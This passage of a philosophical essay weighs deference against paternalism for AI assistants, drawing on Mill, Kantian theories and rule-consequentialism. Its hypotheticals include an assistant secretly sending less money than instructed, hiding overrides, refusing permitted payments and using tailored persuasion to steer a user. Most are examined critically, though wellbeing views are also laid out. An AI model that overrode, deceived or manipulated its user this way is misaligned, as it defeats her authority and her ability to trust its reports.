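A better predictor could go further by forecasting how much a person would learn from each decision, leaving her the instructive ones and overriding the rest. If she has refused the same bad insurance offer many times and is about to accept it because she is tired, letting her accept may teach her very little. Bankruptcy might teach her a lot, but it would also leave her with fewer decisions to practise on. In remarks on government that Dworkin quotes, Mill conceded that those who most need to be made wiser and better usually want it least. He was discussing what governments might usefully provide, not what they should compel, but a paternalist who cares about development could use the concession to defend compulsion.

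Defenders of Mill can answer that no single decision can be judged by itself, since judgment comes from a long habit of choosing. That is a good reason to count the cost properly. Suppose each override lowers, by a tenth of a percentage point, the chance that a person gets any later decision right, and that she has 2,000 such decisions ahead of her. One override then costs her two extra mistakes on average. This is a high price for a slightly better laptop. It is a low one for keeping her home, if the later mistakes are ordinary ones. The habit of choosing raises the cost of an override without making it infinite. (Whether an assistant should weigh that cost each time or follow a firm rule is a different matter.)

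The estimate also assumes that she makes the 2,000 later decisions without help. If the assistant will prevent those mistakes too, her weaker judgment harms her less, just as poor mental arithmetic does little harm to someone who always has a calculator. A reliable and permanent assistant therefore reduces both the practical value of good judgment and the need to exercise it. The assistant might still fail or begin to serve someone else, and McCord points out that people who have lost the habit of judging are the least able to notice such a change. But a predictor could in principle estimate that risk.

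In *On Liberty*, Mill grants that a man might be "guided in some good path, and kept out of harm's way" without developing any judgment, but asks what his "comparative worth as a human being" will be. Here Mill treats good judgment as valuable because it is part of being an admirable person, or of living well, rather than because of the decisions it produces. No record of successful overrides could therefore show that it was unnecessary.

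### "His own mode"

Mill's argument from individuality appears in one sentence of *On Liberty*. If a person has "any tolerable amount of common-sense and experience", his own way of laying out his life is best simply "because it is his own mode", whatever its merits otherwise. This condition is a threshold, and the investor still meets it when somebody builds a machine with more common sense than she has. If the argument works, it doesn't depend on who knows best. Whether it escapes the contingency objection depends on why a way of life should be better for being one's own.

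One possibility is that choosing causes wellbeing. People choose what fits them, enjoy having chosen it, and grow through the effort. Mill's comparison with coats comes almost immediately after the sentence about "his own mode", which suggests that he had at least some of this in mind. On this reading, the lost wellbeing is part of *c*, the loss from being overridden, and an assistant may override whenever the gain is larger than *c*. It could also try to reduce *c* by refusing tactfully or hiding what it had done.

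Another possibility is that choosing is part of wellbeing, as friendship might be. In *On Liberty*, Mill calls individuality "one of the elements of well-being" in a chapter title and complains that few people see any "intrinsic worth" in spontaneity. If living by her own decisions is part of what makes the investor's life go well, she loses something when the assistant secretly sends $15,000 instead of $40,000, even if she never finds out or feels worse.

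But a large enough gain can still outweigh this loss, just as it can outweigh humiliation. Deference is right in every case only if choosing has absolute priority, so that no other kind of gain could make up for losing any of it, and that is very hard to believe. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Arneson points out that a seat belt law and a theocracy that dictates almost every important choice both interfere with self-determination, but to vastly different degrees. He calls an absolute ban on interference "fanaticism" when the interference is slight and the good at stake is enormous.

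Even absolute priority might not protect the investor, since an assistant could refuse the payment because she will have more to decide later if she keeps her savings. To rule this out, one would have to say that the assistant must respect the choice in front of it rather than produce as much choosing as possible, and that is no longer a claim about how well her life goes.

Besides the utilitarian argument, Dworkin finds one in Mill that relies on "the absolute value of the choice itself". On this argument, being able to choose is good whether or not the choice is wise, and coercing someone for his own good denies his status as an independent person. This is the non-contingent argument in *On Liberty*, so better forecasts don't affect it.

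Dworkin nevertheless thinks that it permits some paternalism. Mill would not enforce a contract by which a man sold himself into slavery, and Dworkin thinks the main reason is to preserve the man's liberty to make future choices. From this Dworkin derives a narrow principle that allows interfering with a person to preserve a wider range of freedom for that person. An assistant might try to use that principle to justify overriding the investor, since losing her savings would limit what she could do later.

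Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, defends Mill's absolute ban against Dworkin's principle and a similar proposal by Feinberg. He distinguishes freedom, the opportunity to act on one's desires, from autonomy, which involves making voluntary choices about one's own life and taking responsibility for the results. An override might leave the investor with more freedom in five years, but it would reduce her autonomy now, because someone else would have made a decision that was hers to make. The assistant could not avoid this objection by calling her choice involuntary merely because it was unwise, since impulsive and irrational acts can also express a person's settled character.

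The two interpretations give different answers about the restaurant. Dworkin's allows the argument that an override is justified if it protects enough of the investor's later freedom, so forecasts matter again, though now they are forecasts of freedom instead of happiness. The interpretation in *Mill versus Paternalism* rules that argument out, which makes it the safer answer to a superior predictor. But Arneson, who once defended it, later came to regard absolute bans of this kind as fanatical.

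Mill probably meant that choosing is part of wellbeing, since he was a utilitarian and expressly declined to rely on any right independent of utility. Someone who wants to resist every beneficial override needs the view that choosing matters apart from wellbeing. That person must be willing to send the $40,000 even when certain that doing so will make the investor's life worse, after counting the value to the investor of making her own choice. Sending it may be right, but it can't be justified by the investor's wellbeing.

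## Does the Kantian reply escape the problem?

Someone who would send the $40,000 even though it will make the investor's life worse needs a reason that isn't about her wellbeing. The Kantian reason is that a competent adult has authority over her own life because she is a rational agent, able to set goals for herself and act on reasons. The decision about the restaurant is hers in much the same way as the money is. If her assistant overrides her, it wrongs her, even if the restaurant fails and she is better off for not having invested.

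Kantians reject premise 1 of the contingency objection, that the only reason to defer to the user is that deferring makes her better off. They can accept that some overrides would benefit people and that a good enough predictor could identify which ones would. But those overrides would still wrong people for their own good, and benefiting someone doesn't generally excuse wronging her.

Secret overrides are a harder problem for the wellbeing argument than for the Kantian, because the loss of autonomy may harm the user less if she never finds out. Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, describes Ernest, whose friend Sabina is secretly paying off his debts. He would be very upset to learn of it, but the possibility has never occurred to him, so she isn't acting against any wish he has formed. Groll thinks she is surely still treating him paternalistically. The investor whose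 assistant quietly sends $15,000 has a stronger complaint than Ernest, since she has formed a wish and stated it. On the Kantian view, the assistant wrongs her by changing the sum, and hiding the change doesn't reduce the wrong.

### Weighing a decision and obeying it

Two of Groll's characters need a feeding tube and refuse it. Bob understands that the operation has small risks and large benefits, but doesn't think it is worth it. Carl is confused about where he is, doesn't understand the risks and benefits, and has conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor.

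Suppose neither man gets the tube. The person deciding for Carl has weighed the benefits of the tube against the distress of forcing surgery on him and the value of letting him shape his own life, and his refusal has tipped the balance. Groll calls a will that counts in this way "substantially decisive". Bob's refusal is more like an order that only he may give. It removes the medical benefits from the doctor's deliberation rather than outweighing them. Groll calls a will that counts in this way "structurally decisive".

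A doctor might weigh Bob's refusal as if he were Carl, decide that it is reason enough not to intervene, and leave Bob alone. On Groll's account, she would still be failing to respect Bob, even though she did what he wanted because he wanted it.

An assistant guided by the wellbeing argument treats every user like Carl. It weighs the investor's wish to invest and the harm of overriding her against its forecast, and may well send the money. But it does what she asked only because the calculation came out in her favour, and a worse forecast would have changed the result. A Kantian can say that she never had the final decision, even if the assistant predicted badly and always complied.

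Conly (2013), who defends coercive paternalism in *Against Autonomy*, quotes the philosopher Stephen Darwall's version of the view she opposes. Darwall writes that the main objection to paternalists is that they fail to recognise "the authority that persons have to demand, within certain limits", that others let them choose for themselves, rather than that they are likely to be wrong about what benefits us. More accurate forecasts don't affect that authority.

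This explains why a doctor may not operate on Bob, but it explains less clearly why an assistant has to carry out a payment, since refusing to help someone usually leaves her free to act. Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, discusses a similar case. Fatima's doctors have told her that loud concerts may soon destroy her hearing, and her friend Rob hides his car keys so that she can't drive to one. The car is Rob's, so he violates no property right. But Groll argues that every competent adult has a right that others not act solely or mainly for her good without her authorisation, which can be implicit, and that Rob violates this right. Rob could keep the keys because he needed the car, but not just to protect her hearing. Presents and surprise parties are usually fine, because the giver has reason to think they are welcome.

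Jonathan Parry has a closely related theory. LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026) summarises it as the view that each competent person has a right to control how others may use her good, just as she controls how they may use her body or property. In a talk with the same title, Parry (2024) argued that once someone has rejected a benefit, others may not cite it to justify what they do to her.

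If Parry is right, the last step of the contingency objection fails too. Once the investor has heard the forecast and insisted on going ahead, the assistant can't cite the money she would save as its reason for refusing. Kalle Grill thought it unreasonable to say that a person's own good never counts in favour of limiting her liberty, but Parry's comparison with property makes that claim more plausible. If a homeowner turns down a free coat of paint, the painter may not paint the house on the ground that it would look better, even though it would.

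### Where is the insult?

Other philosophers hold that paternalism is wrong because of what the paternalist thinks of the person. On Seana Shiffrin's broad account, a paternalist substitutes her own judgment for another's because she considers it superior. Begon's *Recent Work on Paternalism* gives two less obvious examples. Someone who interrupts a questioner at a conference to put the question more eloquently is a paternalist in Shiffrin's sense, even though nobody's welfare is at stake. So is someone who agrees with a smoker that she should quit, then hides her cigarettes because he doubts her willpower, though not her judgment.

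Jonathan Quong defines paternalism more narrowly, as trying to improve someone's life because you think she couldn't manage the matter well herself, even with the relevant information. He objects that this treats an adult as if she lacked, at least for the moment, the ability to pursue her own good rationally, and gives her a lower status than the paternalist gives himself. Telling her a fact she couldn't have known doesn't imply that she lacks this ability or has a lower status.

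These accounts have trouble with an AI that is right. Suppose the investor has overrated four friends' businesses in a row and is now overrating a fifth, and her assistant believes this on excellent evidence. It is hard to see how a true and well-supported belief could be an insult. Conly notes that assuming the man on the street can't do quantum mechanics degrades nobody. In her view, respect can require only that we treat people according to their real abilities. Turner, in *Paternalism at a Distance*, also argues against Quong that a negative judgment about someone need not deny her equal moral status.

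If paternalism insults people by underestimating them, the insult disappears when the estimate is correct, so the objection to paternalism depends on prediction after all. Quong could reply that the insult lies in ranking someone below oneself, even accurately. But Begon reports Peter de Marneffe's answer that a paternalist may think only that someone's rationality is imperfect in the way everyone's is. Governments also substitute their judgment for drivers' when they set speed limits, and few drivers feel insulted.

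David Enoch suggested a better account in 2016. As Begon explains it, we wrong someone by acting on the belief that she will choose badly, not by holding that belief when the evidence strongly supports it. Her autonomy gives other people an exclusionary reason, which is a reason to disregard certain other reasons when deciding what to do. A judge who has seen reliable but inadmissible evidence of guilt may be in a similar position. She can believe that the defendant did it, but she must not convict on that basis. An assistant could likewise believe that the investor is making a mistake and tell her so, then disregard that belief when deciding whether to send the money. Groll once favoured the idea that paternalism is wrong because its motive is insulting, but by 2018 criticisms from de Marneffe and Enoch had more or less persuaded him to give it up.

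Conly's defence of paternalism doesn't transfer neatly to AI, though. Critics complain that paternalism makes some people the superiors of others. Conly answers that everyone reasons badly at times, experts included. Ordinary people, no wiser than others, can make paternalistic laws at a calm moment for themselves to follow when they are tempted. But an assistant that overrides its user because it predicts better is claiming the kind of superiority that Conly says no group of people has.

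An assistant also singles its user out. Turner thinks paternalism suits the distant relationship between state and citizen better than the close one between friends, partly because the state can treat everyone alike. A helmet law covers careful riders as well as reckless ones, and so accuses no one in particular. The assistant's refusal is a judgment on one woman and her choice of friends. (She might mind this less from software than from a person, since few people resent a calculator for being better at arithmetic.)

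### Conly's case against deference

Conly also argues that respecting people doesn't require letting them choose. If the man beside her were about to drink antifreeze, thinking it was a sports drink, she would warn him. If he didn't believe her, she would grab his arm. She thinks letting him drink it out of respect for his decision would be gratuitous cruelty.

Conly adds that the law already restricts people for one another's benefit, by making them pay taxes and stopping them from hitting their neighbours. She thinks restricting someone for their own benefit should be easier to justify, because that person at least gets something in return. She borrows an example from Judith Thomson in which a tree has crushed an unconscious man and only an amputation will save him. Most people would let surgeons take his leg to save him, but not a bystander's.

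Kantians answer that laws against assault enforce the victim's claim against the attacker. Nobody but the investor herself could have a claim that she keep her savings, and if she has one, she has waived it. The surgeons can't ask the man under the tree, but Conly admits that if he were awake and refused, most people, including Thomson, would think the surgeons had to accept his decision. Conly also points out that the law sometimes ignores consent, for instance when someone agrees to a serious beating for money. This suggests that a person's authority is limited, but it doesn't show that she has no authority.

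Conly's argument is also narrower than it may seem, because she would interfere only when people choose means that stop them from getting what they themselves want in the long run. This might apply to the investor if she expects a profit. But if she wants to stand by her friend and accepts that she may lose the money, she hasn't chosen the wrong means to her goal.

### Does knowing better confer authority?

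The political philosopher David Estlund argued in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that being right doesn't make someone the boss. He was arguing against rule by experts, but the point also applies to AI assistants. A record of accurate forecasts is an excellent reason to believe the next one, but it doesn't by itself give the forecaster the right to decide.

Groll explains that obedience differs from belief because the force of a demand doesn't depend on how well it reflects what is good. If someone knows that a claim is false, an expert's assertion of it gives her no reason to believe it. But a demand can give her a reason to comply even when she knows that complying will do no good, as when a homeowner asks a visitor to leave for no sensible reason.

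Joseph Raz, by contrast, argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally legitimate if people would do better at acting on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment. An accurate enough assistant might meet this test for decisions about its user's savings. If so, its authority would come from predicting well, and the contingency objection would return.

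Darwall replies, in Groll's summary, that someone can pass Raz's test for authority without having any. Suppose the investor would always do better by following her accountant cousin's instructions about money. It would be foolish to ignore him, but he has no right to her obedience, and she does not wrong him by disobeying. Most people would agree about the cousin, and it is hard to see why a more accurate cousin, or a machine, would have that right.

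Raz's theory also gives limited support to overriding. It describes directives, which a person still has to act on herself, and an assistant that secretly sends $15,000 hasn't directed her to do anything. Raz made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Investing in a friend's restaurant may be one of them, but somebody has to judge how much more important deciding for herself is, and a large enough loss might make deciding correctly more important.

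Groll leaves open where the user's authority comes from. People may have this authority because it protects their interests. The user's order would then settle the matter in each case, whatever the forecast, but the practice of giving people such authority would depend on the good it does. Better prediction would therefore threaten the whole practice rather than individual decisions. Enoch's exclusionary reason might have the same weakness. In a paper on adaptive preferences (preferences that people have adjusted to fit their circumstances), Enoch treats consent as important because autonomy is valuable and makes a person's life better.

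On the other, more thoroughly Kantian view, people have authority over their own good simply because they can set ends for themselves, and this authority doesn't depend on results. This escapes the contingency objection, but it needs a defence. Groll sketches the idea without claiming to have established it, and Conly says that an appeal to this kind of right itself needs an argument. A Kantian could answer that every moral theory rests on some claim it can't prove further, and that this is also true of the claim that wellbeing matters.

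### When the harm is large enough

Begon finds that even the strongest opponents of paternalism usually claim only that there is a presumption against it. Every instance of hard paternalism violates the right Groll defends, but he doesn't think the right is absolute, and he finds it implausible that hard paternalism is never justified. If the investor were about to sign away her home and pension to a swindler she had met online, and warnings had not changed her mind, many Kantians would allow the assistant to hold the payment.

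Once there is a threshold, better prediction can change who may be overridden. Suppose that 300 people are each about to make a risky loan. Losing one's home counts as a loss of 100, and an assistant may override someone only to prevent an expected loss of more than 60. (The numbers are invented and leave out the loss of autonomy from being overridden.) A crude predictor gives each person a 30% chance of losing her home. The expected loss is then 30 for everybody, so the assistant may override nobody. A better predictor gives 100 of these people a 90% chance and the other 200 no chance. The expected loss for the 100 is now 90, so the assistant may override them. Better prediction has removed a third of the group's protection from being overridden, although the threshold and the number of people who will lose their homes are the same.

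Pope, a legal scholar who sets out conditions for justified hard paternalism, suspects that many theories of this kind are consequentialist underneath, because they work only by appealing to the person's benefit. That is fair about cases above the threshold, but it doesn't show that benefits decide the cases below it. A wellbeing theorist would refuse the investor's payment once confident that refusing would bring a net gain of any size. For a Kantian, a loss of $40,000 that leaves her with a home and a job probably falls below the threshold, however sure the assistant is.

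Even above the threshold, the two views disagree about what the assistant owes her afterwards. A Kantian thinks a justified override still infringes her right, so she is entitled to know about it, and perhaps to an apology or compensation. If only her wellbeing matters and the override improved it, the assistant has nothing to apologise for, and it should probably keep quiet if telling her would upset her.

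### Who counts as competent?

A person's decision settles the matter only if she is competent to make it, so Kantians need a test of competence. This test can harmlessly depend on some facts. For example, if an assistant can recognise from someone's messages that she is in a manic episode, a Kantian will want it to take that into account. The question is whether better prediction could make ordinary adults count as incompetent too.

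The Kantian reply might not escape the problem if its standard for a voluntary choice is demanding. Joel Feinberg allowed protection from choices that aren't voluntary enough, and Begon lists faults that can make a choice less than fully voluntary, including coercion, ignorance of relevant facts, a disturbed emotional state, mistaken reasoning and a lack of careful thought. Few decisions are free of all these. An assistant with years of a user's messages could find a fault in nearly any decision she made, then override her while claiming to respect her voluntary choices.

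Disbelief is an especially hard case. Conly's man had heard that the drink was antifreeze but didn't believe it. If that means he doesn't know the facts, an investor who hears an accurate forecast and rejects it may not know them either. She would then count as uninformed whenever she disagreed with a reliable predictor, which is the only time she needs protection from being overridden. Conly uses this difficulty to argue that no clear line separates informed choices from uninformed ones. She says that smokers "kinda" know that smoking is dangerous, since they know the facts but don't apply them to themselves.

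A Kantian can avoid most of this by testing a person's abilities rather than their conclusions. Bob is competent because he understands what the doctor tells him and can explain his refusal, and he doesn't have to agree with her. The test should also require a fixed level of understanding for the decision at hand, so that a better predictor doesn't change who passes. If competence meant deciding nearly as well as the best decision-maker available, each improvement in AI would disqualify more people, until AI assistants were as entitled to override adults as adults are to override toddlers.

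Somebody still has to choose the level, and Begon warns that the choice can itself be paternalistic. People who distrust a certain group, or who distrust anyone inclined to make a certain kind of choice, may set the level so that those people fall below it. A company that profits from holding its customers' savings could set it so that customers who want to withdraw their money fall below it.

### What rational people would agree to

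Dworkin tried to justify some paternalism by consent, mostly hypothetical consent. Because we all know that people are sometimes irrational, weak-willed or ignorant, he argues, it would be prudent to take out "social insurance policies" by letting others restrain us in limited ways. He asks which restrictions fully rational people would accept, and suggests three kinds of decision: those that are dangerous and hard to reverse, such as taking an addictive drug; those made under extreme pressure, such as suicide, for which he proposes an enforced waiting period; and those involving risks that people know about but don't properly take in.

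A month's hold on the investor's payment resembles Dworkin's waiting period. It would be harder to defend than a hold of a few days, because he also says that authorities must use the least restrictive means, even at great expense. An assistant would have to try advice first, then a short delay, before holding the payment for a month.

How much insurance it is rational to buy depends on the insurer. Dworkin wanted strict limits because of the "ignorance, ill-will and stupidity" of lawmakers. A good predictor would be less ignorant and less stupid, so rational people might grant it wider powers. He also proposed a demanding standard of proof, by which it is better that two people ruin themselves than that one loses her liberty unjustly. Taken literally, this makes a mistaken override twice as bad as failing to prevent a ruin, so the assistant would have to be at least two-thirds sure it was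 right before overriding someone. The assistant in the earlier example was right in 63% of its disagreements with its user, so it would fail this standard. If its overall accuracy rose from 80% to 85%, it would be right in about 71% of them and would pass.

So hypothetical consent brings the facts back in more fully than a threshold does. It is also doubtful that it respects the investor's will. She has said yes to the restaurant, and it isn't clear why the answer of an imaginary, fully rational version of her should replace her own. Dworkin criticised a similar claim, that we don't really oppose a person's will when we make her do what she would want if she were rational. He thought it better to admit that we are interfering with her.

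### Consent in advance

Real consent, by contrast, can justify overriding what someone later asks for. Dworkin's example is Odysseus, who has his men tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he later asks to be set free. When he hears the Sirens and asks, they are entitled to keep him tied up, because he gave the order to guard against that change of mind.

The investor could do something similar. If she knows that she can't say no to friends, she could tell her assistant in January to refuse any transfer of more than $10,000 to a friend's business until the end of the year, whatever she says later. When it refuses one in June, it is carrying out her decision, not overriding her. Deference still depends on a fact here, namely that she gave the instruction. But a Kantian should welcome that, because the objection was to making deference depend on how her life would go.

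Conly says a person can make rules for herself at a calm moment but can't bind herself to follow them, and she sees the ability to bind people as an advantage of legislation. An assistant that reliably carried out instructions like the one in January would weaken that argument, because people who wanted to bind themselves could do so without restricting anyone else.

Some of the June cases will be hard. The friend's business may be a much better prospect than anything she had in mind in January, or she may have changed her mind after thinking it over calmly. Her consent covers the pressure she foresaw, but it isn't obvious that it covers either case. She could settle the question in advance by adding a waiting period, after which the instruction lapses if she still wants to invest.

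A general clause in the terms of service, such as a box she once clicked allowing the assistant to "act in her best interests", is much weaker evidence of consent. Dworkin says that broad agreements of this kind are close to a blank cheque and need carefully defined limits. Groll allows that some relationships include an open-ended permission. Romantic partners do all sorts of things for each other's good without asking, and a student accepts that a professor may demand a draft. But such permission is limited and depends on what both sides understand the relationship to be, so someone who uses an assistant to pay her bills hasn't thereby agreed to let it judge her friendships.

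In "Outsourcing Self-Government" (2010), Mikhail Valdman argued that making one's own decisions has little value in itself. If others could manage a person's affairs better than she could, judged by her own values, it might be reasonable for her to hand everything over to them. This would be a serious objection to a Kantian who thought that people should defer to her because running her own life is so good for her, but not to one who thought they should defer because she has authority over it. Someone who gets nothing out of gardening may sensibly hire a gardener, but a gardener still needs her permission to work on her garden. Valdman's argument likewise supports letting her delegate her decisions, but doesn't give an assistant the right to take over when she has declined.

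Permanent delegation raises a separate problem. Mill would not have enforced a contract in which someone sold himself into slavery, and a Kantian has a similar reason to reject a permanent transfer of all one's decisions, because it would end the authority that makes the agreement binding. A user who could take back control at any time would keep that authority, as long as she still knew how to use it.

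### Is advice enough?

None of this may seem necessary. If the assistant knows that the restaurant will fail, it can tell her, and she should listen if the forecast is reliable. Shiffrin regards reasoned discussion as the respectful alternative to paternalism, because it appeals to a person's judgment instead of bypassing it.

Advice often fails, however. When Conly was writing, about 20% of American adults smoked, after decades of warnings on every packet. She thinks knowing about biases helps little, because people can't tell when one is affecting them. A personal assistant could do better than a printed warning, since it can answer questions and return to the subject later. But some people will understand everything it tells them and go ahead anyway, and for a Kantian the assistant may then do nothing more.

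Advice can also be too persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in "AI systems out-persuade expert humans" (June 2026) that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Talking someone out of a plan she cares about is probably harder than getting her to donate. But an assistant can know its user better than a canvasser does. If it can predict what she would choose after hearing each of several messages, it can pick the one that makes her give up the restaurant. It would then control the outcome about as fully as if it had refused the payment, and she would believe the decision was her own.

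Begon describes George Tsai's argument that even rational persuasion can be paternalistic. Giving someone reasons before she has had a chance to think can pre-empt her deliberation, and it may express distrust of her ability to weigh those reasons. This gives an assistant reason to be careful about timing, but it hardly justifies withholding a forecast she would want to know, particularly when she is about to send the money.

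A Kantian cares whether the assistant helps her decide or produces her decision. An assistant that helps her gives its forecast, states how sure it is and what it may have missed, and includes the best case for investing. It would do the same for a user it expected to agree. If she still decides to invest, it doesn't try a different argument each evening until she gives in. This restrained persuasion will prevent fewer bad investments than the most effective persuasion would, so a developer who measured success only by users' later wellbeing would have a reason to remove the restraint.

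## Can a consequentialist defend a firm rule of deference?

Some consequentialists argue that assistants should follow a firm rule of deference because people fare better with assistants that treat a user's decision as final than with assistants that reconsider it. If the investor decides to send the $40,000, an assistant following this rule sends it without asking whether this particular payment is for the best. Kantians reach nearly the same practical conclusion, but they hold that her decision settles the matter because she has authority over her own life. Consequentialists can't rest the rule on that authority.

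### Justifying a rule and applying it

Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, imagines a boy asking his father why a man called J went to jail. The father says that J robbed a bank. If the boy asks why people put one another in jail at all, the father says that it protects good people from bad ones. A judge who jailed an innocent man to protect society would be deciding a case by a reason meant for legislators, who choose the rules. Similarly, the assistant sends the money because the investor told it to, and people have assistants that follow such instructions because they benefit from the arrangement. A forecast about one restaurant gives the assistant no reason to refuse, though forecasts about many such cases might give somebody a reason to change the rule.

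Rawls also invents an institution called "telishment", in which officials may frame an innocent man when they believe it will benefit society. Framing one man might deter a wave of cruel crimes, but the institution is much harder to defend, because nobody could check the officials, and people would never know whether a convict was guilty or whether they would be framed next. An assistant with the power to alter payments secretly creates a similar problem. By sending $15,000 instead of $40,000, it may save this investor $25,000, but once people know that such assistants exist, no user can be sure that her payments went out as ordered.

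Promises are Rawls's other example. Someone who makes a promise gives up the option of doing whatever seems best later, so that other people can make plans. If she breaks it and explains only that breaking it was best on the whole, she misunderstands what a promise is, just as a batter who asks for four strikes because four would be best on this occasion misunderstands the rules of baseball.

Some rules only summarise what has usually turned out best. A doctor might conclude from experience that it is better not to tell dying patients their diagnosis. She may drop that rule whenever she can see that it gives the wrong result, and people who calculated flawlessly would have no use for such rules. A superior predictor can likewise discard "do what the user decides" if it only summarises how badly overriding people has usually turned out, but better prediction doesn't make the rule redundant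 if it defines a practice, as the rules of promising do.

Following instructions is at least partly a practice, like honouring cheques. A bank that paid out whatever sum it thought wise would not be honouring cheques. But Rawls's distinction between justifying a practice and justifying an action within it doesn't settle which practice to have. A legislator could propose that assistants carry out instructions unless they foresee a large loss, and the idea of an instruction doesn't rule this out. Defenders of deference therefore have to show that this practice would work worse than the one they favour.

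### Archangels and everyone else

R. M. Hare explained why a utilitarian might hold firmly to such a rule in *Ethical Theory and Utilitarianism* (1976; in the collection *Utilitarianism and Beyond*). He imagines an archangel who knows all the facts and can decide each case by working out what would do the most good. If the archangel had ordinary children, he would teach them general principles that they could not break without feeling great repugnance, because they would lack the time and information to decide each case his way, and the self-control to avoid fooling themselves. He would choose the principles whose acceptance brought people's conduct closest to what he would decide himself.

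A person with this upbringing will sometimes do the wrong thing. She may refuse to let down a close friend even though she could have known that, in this unusual case, letting him down would be best. Hare calls this a good action, though a misguided one. Developers who trained an assistant to defer in the same spirit would expect it to send some payments that it would have been better to refuse, and would accept this for the sake of how it acts in all the other cases.

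But Hare adjusts the principles to the person. Sophisticated people can handle more complex principles, and the more they resemble the archangel, the more often they can risk acting against them. A system that forecast people's lives very well would be somewhat closer to the archangel. It might still have reasons to defer, but ignorance and haste would no longer be among them.

In *Mill on Liberty*, Ten (1980) asks whether a utilitarian could defend a prohibition as strict as Mill's, and considers an argument from the philosopher Rolf Sartorius. Sartorius argued that utilitarians should forbid a whole class of acts if most of them do harm, a few do good, and attempts to pick out the good ones usually fail. Acts that override competent adults may well be such a class at present. But premise 3 of the contingency objection is that a good enough predictor can pick out the good ones. A better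 predictor would add to the few that Sartorius thought legislators could already identify, such as laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets or forbid swimming after dark at unguarded beaches.

Ten thinks Mill wanted firmer protection than this kind of argument can provide. A utilitarian has to count every pleasure and pain, including the distress of bigots and the satisfaction people get from seeing private vices punished. Mill's critic James Fitzjames Stephen counted them and rejected Mill's principle on utilitarian grounds. By the same reasoning, if the public enjoyed seeing reckless investors stopped, that enjoyment would count, though perhaps only a little, against a rule of deference.

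Ten also doubts that Mill could have accepted Hare's solution. Mill feared that beliefs would harden into dogma, so he would have wanted people to remember why they hold a principle. People who remember the reasons will notice when those reasons no longer apply. On Ten's reading, Mill regards a person's own good as the wrong kind of reason for coercing her. That view is closer to Enoch's exclusionary reasons than to any calculation of consequences.

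### The collapse objection

David Lyons argued in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965) that some kinds of rule-utilitarianism require exactly the same acts as act-utilitarianism. Suppose the rule is "Carry out the user's informed decisions about her own money", and that refusing the investor would leave her better off, even counting all the harms of refusing. The rule would then do better with the exception "unless the money is for a friend's restaurant that is going to fail", which improves the result in her case and leaves other cases unchanged.

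The new rule's exception needs an exception of its own, because some users can afford the loss and would gladly accept it to stand by a friend. Every case in which the rule does worse than some alternative justifies another amendment. Eventually the rule requires the assistant to defer unless an override would do better, which is the act-consequentialist position. J. J. C. Smart similarly argued, in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, written with Bernard Williams, that an adequate rule-utilitarianism would have only one rule, to maximise probable benefit.

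The collapse objection works against theories that judge a rule by what happens when people comply with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that rule-consequentialists now usually ask what happens when people accept a rule, because acceptance has effects of its own, such as reassuring people or changing their incentives. One rule can therefore be worse than another even if every act it requires is the best one available at the time. An investor whose assistant deferred "unless an override would do better" might stop telling it about her friends' businesses, and its forecasts would get worse. The objection succeeds only if effects like these are too small to matter.

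### Rule worship

Even if firm deference is the best rule, it isn't obvious why anyone should follow it when breaking it would do more good. Smart made this objection in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956). Suppose following a rule gives the best result 99% of the time. The rule is a good guide for someone who is in a hurry or can't trust her own impartiality. But Smart thought it would be "rule worship" to follow the rule after working out the consequences, if she trusts her calculation completely and knows that this case belongs to the other 1%.

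In the savings example, suppose the assistant knows that the restaurant will close, that losing the money will hurt the investor more than a refusal would, and that nobody else will be affected. Rule-consequentialists value the rule because it is good for people, but here following it is bad for the only person affected. They can't answer that deferring is usually better, since nobody disputes that.

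A related charge is that rule-consequentialism is inconsistent. As *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* explains, rule-consequentialists treat one thing as good in itself, then require some acts that produce less of it than an alternative would. Card (2007), in *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism*, describes the resulting dilemma, in which the theory either collapses into act-consequentialism or is inconsistent.

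Brad Hooker's *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) is the best-known recent defence of rule-consequentialism. Hooker holds that an act is wrong if the best code of rules forbids it, and that the best code is the one with the greatest expected value if nearly everyone in each new generation internalised it. He denies that believing this commits anyone to maximising the good. One can accept the theory because it matches our considered moral convictions better than its rivals do and gives those convictions an impartial justification. Someone who wants above all to act in ways she can justify impartially doesn't contradict herself by keeping a rule when breaking it would produce more wellbeing. Card thinks this answer fails, and Hooker's *Rule-consequentialism's essence and rationale* (2026) still discusses collapse, rule worship and incoherence as objections to the theory.

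Even if Hooker is right, his defence of deference differs from the original wellbeing argument, which was that deferring to the investor makes her better off. On his account, the assistant defers because the rule is good for people in general, even though following it leaves her worse off this time.

A test from the economist John Harsanyi's essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond* could make this easier for her to accept. He says we should compare societies by asking which we would prefer if we had an equal chance of occupying any position in them. Before she knew anything about the restaurant, the investor might have preferred a society of deferential assistants, if the people whom firm deference protects from mistaken refusals gain more in total than the others lose. But the gains may turn out not to exceed the losses, in which case the test would not support firm deference.

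The rule also needn't be as rigid as Smart's objection suggests. Hooker's code requires people to prevent disasters, even if that means breaking other rules. Rawls allows someone to break a promise if keeping it would have extremely severe consequences, and Harsanyi makes an exception for extreme emergencies. As with the Kantian's threshold, losing $40,000 probably isn't severe enough to qualify, but better prediction would bring more cases under the exception.

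### Do Hooker's replies work for an AI?

Hooker answers the collapse objection by arguing that "maximise the good", or a code with endless exceptions, would be a bad code for people. It would take great effort to teach, people would make exceptions that suited themselves, and nobody could rely on anybody else. These claims are about human beings, so each should be re-examined when the agent is an AI.

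The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses two codes to illustrate how the difficulty of teaching a code affects its overall value. Once people have accepted it, a simple code would be worth *n* and a more complicated one *n* + 5. But getting people to internalise the code subtracts 1 from the value of the simple code and 7 from that of the complicated one, so the simple code wins by *n* − 1 to *n* − 2. Now suppose teaching an AI the complicated code subtracted only 2, and teaching it the simple one still subtracted 1. The complicated code would win by *n* + 3 to *n* − 1, and would still win as long as teaching it subtracted less than 6.

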